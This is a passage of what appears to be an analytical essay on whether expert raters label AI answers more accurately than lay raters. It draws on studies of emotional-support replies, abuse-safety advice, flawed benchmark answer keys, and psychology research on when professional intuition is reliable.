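Before the AI was fine-tuned, the trained readers tended to reject excerpts that a detection program rated as likely to be AI-written, while the general readers did not. This is one clue to what the trained readers noticed. Stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the effect. After fine-tuning, the program flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, and the effect largely disappeared.

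Someone who has read hundreds of workshop stories may recognise a phrase as a cliché when a general reader has rarely seen it, which would be a difference in knowledge. Or both readers may recognise the cliché, but only one of them minds it. Chakrabarty and colleagues could have tested this by pointing out the clichés to the general readers and asking them to choose again. Without such a test, the preferences fit either explanation.

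### What lay raters overlook in emotional support

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend hasn't answered a message because she is selfish. In the terms of Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, the reply can comfort the person (Soothe), suggest another explanation (Reframe) or agree that the friend is selfish (Endorse). They had GPT-5.6 reply to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts three times, as a friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. Replies in both roles soothed more than those with no role. Replies as a friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while replies as a therapist endorsed less and reframed more.

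Two clinically trained raters then coded 60 of the replies. Separately, 94 lay raters judged 90 replies, including those 60, using a simplified version of the same list of behaviours. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters judging each reply noticed 18 of these, or 60%, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%. They were better at spotting soothing (86%) and slightly better at spotting reframing (67%).

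This is better evidence of a knowledge gap than anything in the other studies, because the researchers asked lay raters whether the behaviour was present, not whether they liked it. A rater who enjoys being agreed with can still report that the reply agrees. The main doubt is about the standard, because the two trained raters had a κ of only 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing, so the concept is hard to apply even with training. But both had agreed on the 30 instances, which were presumably among the clearer cases.

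The lay raters also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference ratings fail to detect endorsement. The warning seems right, but the similar ratings are weak evidence for it. The friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so raters might have given them similar scores even if they had noticed and disliked every instance of endorsement.

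More importantly, the trained raters never said which replies they preferred. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with someone may be right when that person really has been treated badly. Their study shows that laypeople overlook something, but not how much it should count against a reply.

### Confidence in unsafe advice

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, online accounts, trackers and similar tools to monitor or harass a partner. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for people experiencing partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, on questions collected from survivors' accounts and online forums. Two researchers checked the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety against sources such as support organisations and product documentation.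 They graded 268 answers to genuine requests for help and found fault with 86% of them.

Some faults would be hard for a layperson to see. Several answers recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to people worried about spyware. A VPN does nothing about spyware already on the phone. Many others did not warn that an abuser may become more dangerous after losing access to a device.

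The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors, who rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. They rated Aimee best on both, with an average confidence of 2.35 out of 3. But the researchers had judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four. Overall, survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 answers the researchers considered perfect and the others.

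With only 22 perfect answers, the test is weak, and the two groups answered different questions. A person can be quite confident about following bad advice. We would expect such confidence if survivors couldn't see the faults, but nobody asked them to look for any, so we can't tell from the ratings how many they would have found.

The survivors knew things that the researchers did not. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan is difficult when a spouse pays the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument. Fear of retaliation came up 72 times in the comments and money 43 times. Prakash and colleagues, none of whom had experienced partner violence, had anticipated this gap in their knowledge and left it to survivors to judge whether advice was practical.

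The two groups' criticisms also favored different lengths. The researchers marked answers down for missing information. Survivors complained 71 times of feeling overwhelmed, 41 of them about Ruth, and one described a 692-word reply as having "just too many things to do". Adding every missing warning would please the researchers but might give a frightened person too much to act on. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the usual account that experts want complete answers and laypeople want manageable ones. But neither group had to choose between a long, complete answer and a short, partial one, so we don't know how much weight either gives to completeness over brevity.

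### Translation and everyday prompts

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem before chatbots became common. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators evaluate leading systems for two language pairs from a 2020 competition. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the competition's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures matched the professionals' judgments more closely than the crowd workers' ratings did.

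The professionals marked and graded individual errors, while the crowd workers gave overall scores, so some of the improvement may be due to the method. Unlike fiction, a translation can be compared with an original text. A translator who objects to a word can point to what it should have conveyed, and another bilingual reader can check the objection.

MultiPref, a public collection of preference labels, seems well suited to comparing experts with laypeople on everyday prompts. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two raters with graduate-level education labeled each of its about 10,000 pairs of answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to study why raters disagree. They counted 189 raters and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs.

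Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38%, formatting and ambiguous prompts in 20% each, and errors in an answer in only 14%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. But the researchers inferred these causes themselves. If two raters split because one had spotted a subtle error that the researchers also missed, the disagreement would look like a matter of style.

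The analysis sorts disagreements by cause and shows that people differ over how long an answer should be. It does not compare the two groups of raters, so it does not show that graduates differ from other people. A graduate degree is also a weaker qualification than a dietitian's licence, particularly when the question is unrelated to the degree.

Leaving out whether each rater is an expert or a layperson could also affect training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose using signals such as agreement among raters to estimate how strong a preference is. If two experts rejected an answer because of an error, and two crowdworkers missed the error and chose that answer, a method that used only agreement would register a weak preference, even though the experts might have felt strongly.

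### Knowledge gap, weighting difference or undetermined?

The table sorts the main differences by the explanation that the evidence best supports.

| Difference | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters overlook endorsement (Chi and colleagues) | Knowledge gap | The researchers asked whether the behaviour was present, not whether it was good |
| Professional translators rank systems differently from crowd workers (Freitag and colleagues) | Probably a knowledge gap | Bilingual readers can check errors against the original, but the rating method also differed |
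| Survivors trust advice that researchers call unsafe (Prakash and colleagues) | Probably a knowledge gap | Many faults are technical, but nobody asked survivors to find them |
| Raters disagree about length and format (Zhang and colleagues) | Weighting difference | The answers differ in visible ways, but the analysis does not separate experts from other raters |
| Researchers want completeness, survivors want less to do (Prakash and colleagues) | Undetermined | The groups rated different qualities |
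| Cancer specialists are harsher on tone (Ng and colleagues) | Undetermined | They rated different answers and may have pictured different readers |
| Lay raters agree more with an LLM judge (Szymanski and colleagues) | Undetermined | Lay raters gave no reasons |
| Trained writers prefer different prose (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Undetermined | There is no external standard, and nobody tested what general readers had noticed |

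The only entry under weighting differences is about raters in general. None of these studies isolates the difference in weights between experts and laypeople that the usual account describes, because none told lay raters what they had missed and asked them to choose again.

Such differences probably exist. Some survivors, like Paul in the fever example, would surely choose a shorter answer even after learning what it left out. But the evidence so far shows what laypeople fail to notice more clearly than what they value. It is too early to conclude that lay raters who pick the warmer or simpler of two answers care less about being told the truth.

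## How accurate are expert labels when the right answer is known?

The paediatrician in the fever example recognises the right dose by assumption. Researchers have to measure whether real experts pick correct answers more often than lay raters. For that they need pairs with a ground truth, where one answer is known to be right and the other wrong.

### Building a fair test

An exam's answer key can supply the ground truth. For code, researchers can use unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and check that it does what it should.

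Yasunaga and colleagues offer a good method for building the pairs. They had a single model answer each exam question ten times, then paired an answer that reached the correct result with one that didn't. Two answers from the same model tend to be written similarly, so a rater can't succeed just by preferring the better-written one. They dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They also shuffled the order within each pair, in case a judge favours whichever answer comes first.

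Experts, lay raters and LLM judges should then see the same pairs without the answer key. They should say both which answer is correct and which is better, so that a rater who shares Paul's priorities isn't mistaken for one who doesn't know the correct answer.

The test also needs enough pairs. If experts are right 80% of the time and lay raters 70%, researchers need about 300 judgments from each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Szymanski and colleagues, who compared dietitians and psychologists with lay raters, had 25 prompts per field.

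Yasunaga and colleagues tested models on their finished pairs, and the best, from 2024, chose correctly 72% of the time. They write that most models fall short of human performance, but they did not test human raters on these pairs.

### Easy pairs and telltale lengths

Experts will seem to have no advantage if the wrong answer is so absurd that nearly everyone rejects it, or if the question is so hard that even experts guess. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both extremes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had each of four models answer every question 32 times, and generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right.

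Style is harder to control. Even when both answers come from one model, the wrong one may be longer, perhaps because the model writes more when it can't solve the problem. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which picks the longer answer. On most subjects it was right about half the time, so length revealed little about correctness. On programming questions it was right only 31% of the time. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, better than 14 of the 15 reward models and LLM judges in the comparison.

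A lay rater who preferred short answers could have given labels that looked like a software engineer's on those questions. The simplest precaution is to pair answers of similar length. Where that isn't possible, researchers can at least report how well a rule such as "pick the shorter one" would have done.

### When the answer key is another expert

A more serious problem arises when the "right" answers are experts' opinions. In Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, four models labelled financial, medical and legal texts and scored 32% to 43% below human experts on average. But the researchers treated the experts' existing labels as correct, so the experts scored 100% by definition.

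The follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the same design. It leaves out crowdworkers on the grounds that they "might not be able to provide satisfactory annotations" in specialised fields. That may well be true, but showing it would require comparing crowdworkers' labels with experts'.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a procedure for a researcher who can afford only one expert and needs a language model or a non-expert to finish the labelling. It checks which of the two comes closer to the expert's labels. This is sensible for getting more labels like the expert's, but it can't show whether the expert was right.

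The effect on a comparison between experts and lay raters is easy to calculate. Suppose every question has two possible answers, exactly one of them right, and the key is correct with probability k. A rater who is right with probability a, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's, will match the key with probability

ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

The first term covers questions that the rater and the key both get right, and the second covers questions that both get wrong. The table uses a key that is right 80% of the time.

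| Rater | Actually right | Matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Lay rater, mistakes unrelated to the key's | 60% | 56% |
| Expert, mistakes unrelated to the key's | 90% | 74% |
| Expert who makes mistakes only where the key does | 90% | 90% |

The real accuracy gap between the lay rater and either expert is 30 percentage points. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the answer key's, the test shows only the real gap multiplied by 2k − 1, where k is the key's accuracy, which here is 18 points. But if the expert learned from the same textbook as the person who wrote the key, the measured gap can be as large as 34 points. A researcher who doesn't know how much the mistakes overlap can't tell whether the test overstates the expert's advantage.

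Asking more experts doesn't always show which labels are right. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts compared a dataset's official labels for distorted patterns of thinking with labels from a language model. Each expert favoured the two sets about equally often. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, and agreement among the three was low (κ between 0.11 and 0.44 for each pair). The paper concludes that the comparison could neither prove nor disprove the validity of either set.

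*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses experts' agreement with one another, rather than an answer key, as the benchmark for models and crowdworkers. It does so because its three experts, who each made 1,050 judgments, sometimes disagreed for good reasons. This benchmark seems right for empathy, but it measures only reliability, not accuracy.

### Experts and outsiders on GPQA

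The clearest measurement of an expert advantage comes from a multiple-choice exam. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Blind guessing would give 25%. (They worked without AI help, which might narrow the gap today.)

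A preference label compares two answers, not four, so these figures need converting. A crude way is to assume that people either know an answer or guess blindly. On that assumption, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Choosing between one right and one wrong answer, the experts would be right about 77% of the time and the outsiders about 56%. The gap shrinks from 31 points to 21 because guessing works more often with two options. In practice, raters would also see each answer's reasoning, which might help an expert find the flaw or persuade an outsider of something false.

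Even a 21-point gap is probably near the upper end of what to expect, because the researchers wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer and paid the writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong. The gap is real, but selecting questions this way accounts for part of it.

Frick and colleagues had reward models and LLM judges choose between pairs of answers to GPQA questions. Excluding the length-based baseline, these chose the correct answer 53% to 63% of the time. If the conversion is roughly right, the 2024 models were closer to the outsiders than to the experts. The comparison is loose, though, because Frick and colleagues used only questions that their models sometimes got right, and no human judged the pairs.

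Self-reported expertise may also be a poor predictor of accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with training in the subject were right 80.8% of the time, even though English was not their first language. The study suggests that the crowdworking site hadn't made clear that expertise in "English language" meant linguistics. A laboratory that relies on people's own descriptions of their training could pay expert rates for labels that are no more accurate than a lay rater's.

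### What popularity and correctness predict

Half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses verified correctness, and the other half uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. Keeping the halves separate lets researchers compare how well each predicts what a reward model will do in training.

The researchers used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of the same small language model. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answer a reward model scored highest, as the good example, with one it scored lower, as the bad example, and trained that reward model's copy on these pairs. The nine copies then competed on Chatbot Arena, along with some unmodified models, and collected 12,190 votes.

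A reward model's agreement with the earlier visitors' votes was the best predictor of how popular the chatbot trained with it would become. Its accuracy at picking correct answers was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most informative of the five subjects tested. One reward model, InternLM2-20B, picked the correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a smaller version. But visitors clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the smaller model, which scored 1204 on the site's scale, compared with 1173 for the other chatbot.

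The outcome in this experiment was itself a vote, so it isn't surprising that votes predicted it, and the result doesn't show that votes make better training data than verified answers. Frick and colleagues didn't report whether the nine copies had become more accurate. When they adjusted the popularity scores for the style of the answers, the earlier votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while correctness predicted them as well as before. This hints that some of the votes' advantage came from style, though nine reward models are too few to be sure.

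The researchers also assume, without testing it, that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. A rater like Paul would be an exception. The assumption is safer for GPQA questions, where only the final answer is useful, than for advice to a parent.

### How often expert-made answer keys fail

So far the exams' answer keys have counted as correct. Experts wrote or vetted many of these keys, but recent audits of some of the hardest tests for AI have found far more faults than the tests' makers expected.

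The research organisation Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems, with more than 60 mathematicians. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. At the launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a note on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

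The early estimate covered an older version of the collection, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the newer problems probably don't account for all of the difference. The more likely explanation is that a second mathematician, reading a problem that would take a specialist hours or days to solve, misses much of what the first one missed.

Expert vetting can miss flaws even in programming tests, which a computer grades. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the tests. OpenAI had three engineers independently vet each problem before releasing the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the company concluded that 59.4%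 of the 138 had serious flaws.

The auditors found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems they checked. That rate is a poor estimate for the full set of 500, because they checked problems that a strong model kept failing. But it means at least 16% of the full set was faulty, even though three experts had approved each problem.

The most common flaw was a test that rejected good solutions. In one problem, the tests required a new function named "get_annotation", which did not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function another name would have failed.

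OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the other 445.

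### The trouble with hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, with 2,500 questions written by experts around the world (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent and outside specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later did their own check and arrived at 18% instead of 30%.

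One reason for the errors is that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Another reason, according to Ríos, is that the exam's makers selected questions that leading AI models got wrong. A question can pass that filter because it is hard, or because the model's answer is right and the answer key is wrong.

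Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, and removing those leaves 190 in the exam. The models never give the wrong answers listed in the faulty keys, so all 50 faulty questions stay in too. The error rate therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the finished exam (50 out of 240). It would rise further with better models, reaching about half if they solved 95% of the sound questions.

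Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which also develops AI models, reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A repair could fix an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation as well as a wrong answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. After the repairs, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the official answer had been wrong.

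Some of that rise may be circular, because models' attempts helped reviewers find faulty items and models also suggested repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes accepted a model's answer too readily, models would then score higher for matching their own answers.

### From answer keys to preference labels

These error rates don't carry over directly to preference labels, and nobody knows whether labels are more or less accurate than exam answer keys. A rater usually has to recognise the better of two answers to a fairly easy question, which should lead to fewer mistakes than writing the right answer to a question chosen for its difficulty. But a label may rest on one person's reading of two long answers, while several experts had checked many of the exam questions.

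The software tests are closer to rubrics than to preference labels. A test that requires one function name is like a rubric that gives a point for recommending a particular drug when another would work equally well. If a laboratory trains a model to score well on that rubric, the model will learn the rubric writer's habit of choosing that drug as well as the medical knowledge.

The audits also suggest where to look for mistakes. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the key. So when a strong model disagrees with an expert label, a developer shouldn't assume that the model is wrong. A second expert could review those cases first. The developer should also check some labels on which the model and the expert agree, because both may be wrong. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers often found tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix.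 An auditor who looked only at models' failures could easily miss such tests.

Most importantly, the auditors could check an answer by searching for a published result, reworking the mathematics or reading the bug report. Someone who disputes a preference label may have nothing comparable to consult.

### How large is the advantage?

Experts have a well-established advantage on closed questions that take years of specialised study to answer. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, experts scored 31 percentage points higher than non-experts when choosing among four options, which is equivalent to roughly 20 points when choosing between two. The gap should be smaller on easier questions, since lay raters know or can look up more of the answers. For example, the dose for a feverish child is printed on the medicine bottle, so a paediatrician's label might be only slightly more accurate than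 a lay rater's.

For code and mathematics, engineers and mathematicians presumably have a large advantage over people who can't read either. None of the studies above measured it, and a working test or a checked proof is better evidence than anyone's label anyway. The evidence is weaker still for everyday medical and legal advice. (Where the truth takes years to emerge, experience may not help at all.)

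A simple experiment would settle much of this. Experts and lay raters would judge the same pairs without seeing the answer key, and say which answer is correct and which they prefer. Frick and colleagues have already published their pairs. At ten minutes a pair and the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts, 300 expert judgments would cost $12,500.

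## In which fields does professional experience improve judgment?

Nobody can run that experiment on most of the questions professionals judge, such as what to say to a widow, because those questions have no answer key. A developer can still ask whether a profession gives its members a chance to become good at the judgment in question. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s and found that it depends more on the task than on the profession.

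### Two conditions for skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein mostly agreed about intuitive expertise, though they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions in burning buildings while usually considering only one option.

They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. First, the environment must be regular, meaning that what the expert can observe reliably indicates what is true or about to happen. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

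Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. If a laboratory asked such a nurse to write a rubric, the rubric might leave out some of what she knows, and her choices between answers could be better than the reasons she gives for them.

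Stock trading does not meet the first condition. A share's current price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted its future price, so traders can learn little from experience.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. More years on the ward would have made him more confident without improving his judgment.

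Experts can't easily tell whether their own skill is real. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his confidence didn't fade. A developer who gives extra weight to the labels an expert feels sure about may therefore be rewarding confidence without improving accuracy.

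### Shanteau's two lists

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reviewed earlier research to see which professions showed real expertise. Those who did well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly.

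Most experts in the first group judge things that don't change while they examine them, whereas most in the second group have to judge what people will do. Shanteau also found that experts did better when the same task recurred, when they got feedback, and when they could break a problem into parts. This helped him explain why researchers had reached different conclusions about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people like clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at people like physicists. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but appears only under conditions that researchers can specify.

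Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think skill is uneven in this way in most professions, and they call this fractionated expertise.

If they are right, "Are doctors good judges?" is too broad a question for a laboratory to ask, because one preference label can depend on several kinds of judgment. A paediatrician may be excellent at recognising a dehydrated child but no better than anyone else at guessing whether a tired parent will get through a list of nine instructions.

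### Four rating tasks

Below, we apply the two conditions to the kinds of answers that laboratories pay professionals to judge. Our conclusions are inferred from those conditions rather than measured.

Debugging code easily meets both conditions. A programmer who thinks she has found the fault changes a line, runs the program and learns within minutes whether she was right, and she does this thousands of times. She gets much poorer feedback on whether the code will be easy to maintain in five years, since by then she may have changed jobs.

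Reading a contract involves two tasks. The first, noticing that a clause is missing or that two clauses contradict each other, resembles the work of Shanteau's accountants. The text doesn't change, and a colleague or the other side's lawyer will often point out what a lawyer has missed. The second, predicting how a court would read a vague clause, is much harder to learn. Most contracts never reach a court, so a lawyer can use the same wording for twenty years without finding out whether a court would uphold it.

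Whether experience improves a doctor's prognoses depends largely on how soon the outcome comes and whether the doctor hears about it. An intensive care doctor who expects a patient to get worse overnight finds out in the morning. An emergency doctor who sends a feverish child home may hear nothing more, which could mean that the child recovered or that the parents went to another hospital. Feedback on a ten-year prognosis comes too late to teach much, and the treatments may have changed by then.

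Advice on grief is the weakest case for experience improving judgment. Many bereaved people feel better after some months whatever anyone tells them, so most of a counsellor's advice will seem to work. Clients who found her unhelpful may stop coming. She still knows things that lay raters may not, such as which remarks suggest that a grieving person is in danger. Her label may deserve extra weight on whether a reply overlooks such danger, but little on which of two kind replies would be more comforting.

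Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition, the judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. A lawyer who looks up the statute, or a mathematician who works through a proof line by line, doesn't need years of feedback to get the answer right. So the conditions matter more when a rater gives an overall impression than when she has the time and means to check the answer.

### Professionals against formulas

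In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success in education, reoffending and violence. Although the formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, they were more accurate in almost every study.

The later evidence is larger and somewhat more favourable to professionals. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did better in 63 studies and professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Grove and Meehl write in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*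 that the formula is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the human. This is true of 128 of the 136 studies, but about half of those are ties.

Kahneman and Klein don't think these results show that professionals are incompetent. In most of the tasks, every clue was weak, and the formulas were often wrong too. A formula's main advantage is that it gives the same case the same answer every time, whereas a clinician who sees the same file twice may reach different conclusions.

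In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied how accurately 29 clinicians could judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, estimating how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

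This is mildly encouraging for reward modeling, because reward models also imitate the people who label the data. With enough labels, a reward model might average out some of an expert's inconsistency and become more accurate than the expert. It might also fit the inconsistencies, since it is far more flexible than a formula with 11 weights. Either way, it can't correct a mistake that the expert makes every time, such as giving too much weight to one symptom.

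### Suicide and world politics

*Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, by Large and colleagues, found that the odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high among patients in high-risk categories as among those in lower-risk ones. This conflicts with the common claim that clinicians predict suicide little better than chance. The studies varied a good deal, and results had not improved over time.

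An odds ratio of nearly 5 is well above chance, but it helps little with individual patients. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients die by suicide and that 250 of the 1,000 are in the high-risk group. With an odds ratio of about this size, the high-risk group would include about six of the deaths, compared with two or three by chance. But 244 of its 250 members would not die by suicide, and four of the ten deaths would be in the lower-risk group.

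These categories are based on patients' characteristics, so the figure doesn't measure a psychiatrist's own impression of a patient. She also gets poor feedback on her impressions, because suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, and if she admits a man to hospital and he lives, she can't know what would have happened otherwise. When she compares two chatbot replies to a distressed user, she probably knows better than a lay rater which questions to ask, but it is much less clear that she can tell from a few lines of text how much danger the user is in.

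Forecasters of world politics do worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years collecting long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated specialists. His results, published in 2005, showed that the specialists did no better on political events than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they consider impossible. They argue that nobody could have foreseen the course of the 20th century if it depended on whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male or female.

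That last step goes further than Tetlock's result. A tie between specialists and newspaper readers shows that the specialists' training added nothing to their forecasts, but some other person or method might do better. For preference labels, the tie matters more than that possibility. If a user asks whether a government will fall within five years, a political scientist can tell which answer describes the constitution correctly, but her opinion on which forecast is more likely seems to deserve no more weight than a well-read rater's.

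### Labels from radiologists and labels from patients

All these comparisons assume that everyone is trying to predict the right thing. But an expert can give a careful, consistent label that measures something other than what the developer needs. The clearest example comes from knee X-rays.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, according to visible damage such as bony growths and a narrowed joint space. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

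Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this with data on 4,172 people who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The patients had scored the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network on the X-rays of 2,877 patients to predict their reported pain, then tested it on the other 1,295. They measured the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients, and how much of it remained among patients with the same severity.

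| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction from the X-ray | 6.1 | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap than the grade did, both between richer and poorer patients (32% vs. 16%) and between patients with and without a college degree (30% vs. 8%).

Pierson and colleagues tested other explanations for the network's advantage. The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, so its advantage did not come only from recognising race in the images. It still did better after the researchers reduced its predictions to five levels, so its finer scale was not the reason either. The mix of patients used for training did matter. Networks trained on mixed groups explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap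 as the grade did, while a network trained on an equally large group without Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much.

Only the labels changed, while the images stayed the same. A network trained only to copy the radiologists could have matched their grades perfectly and still left 91% of the gap unexplained. Hiring more radiologists to grade the same images wouldn't have solved this. The expert labels still helped the network learn to predict patients' reports, because the researchers also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other features, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

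The radiologists were grading damage on a fixed scale and were not asked to predict pain, so the result doesn't show that they are bad at reading knees. The grade's weakness may come partly from inconsistent grading. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) cites studies in which reliability ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 between graders and from 0.26 to 0.88 when the same person graded again. But the racial gap persisted when Pierson and colleagues used a different X-ray scale, and when they used radiologists' readings of MRI scans. A fair test of the radiologists' skill would be to have them predict pain from the same X-rays, preferably after practice with feedback.

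The network didn't predict individual patients' pain well either. It accounted for 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using. For some purposes, pain is the wrong target. A doctor who wants to know whether a joint has deteriorated since last year needs a measure of damage, even if the patient feels fine.

A laboratory that asks paediatricians which answer about a child's fever is medically better has made a similar choice about what to measure. Their labels may be excellent on that question but not show whether the parent understood what to do that night. Asking parents the next day would measure that more directly, though it wouldn't show whether the advice was safe.

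### Judging an answer is not the same as predicting an outcome

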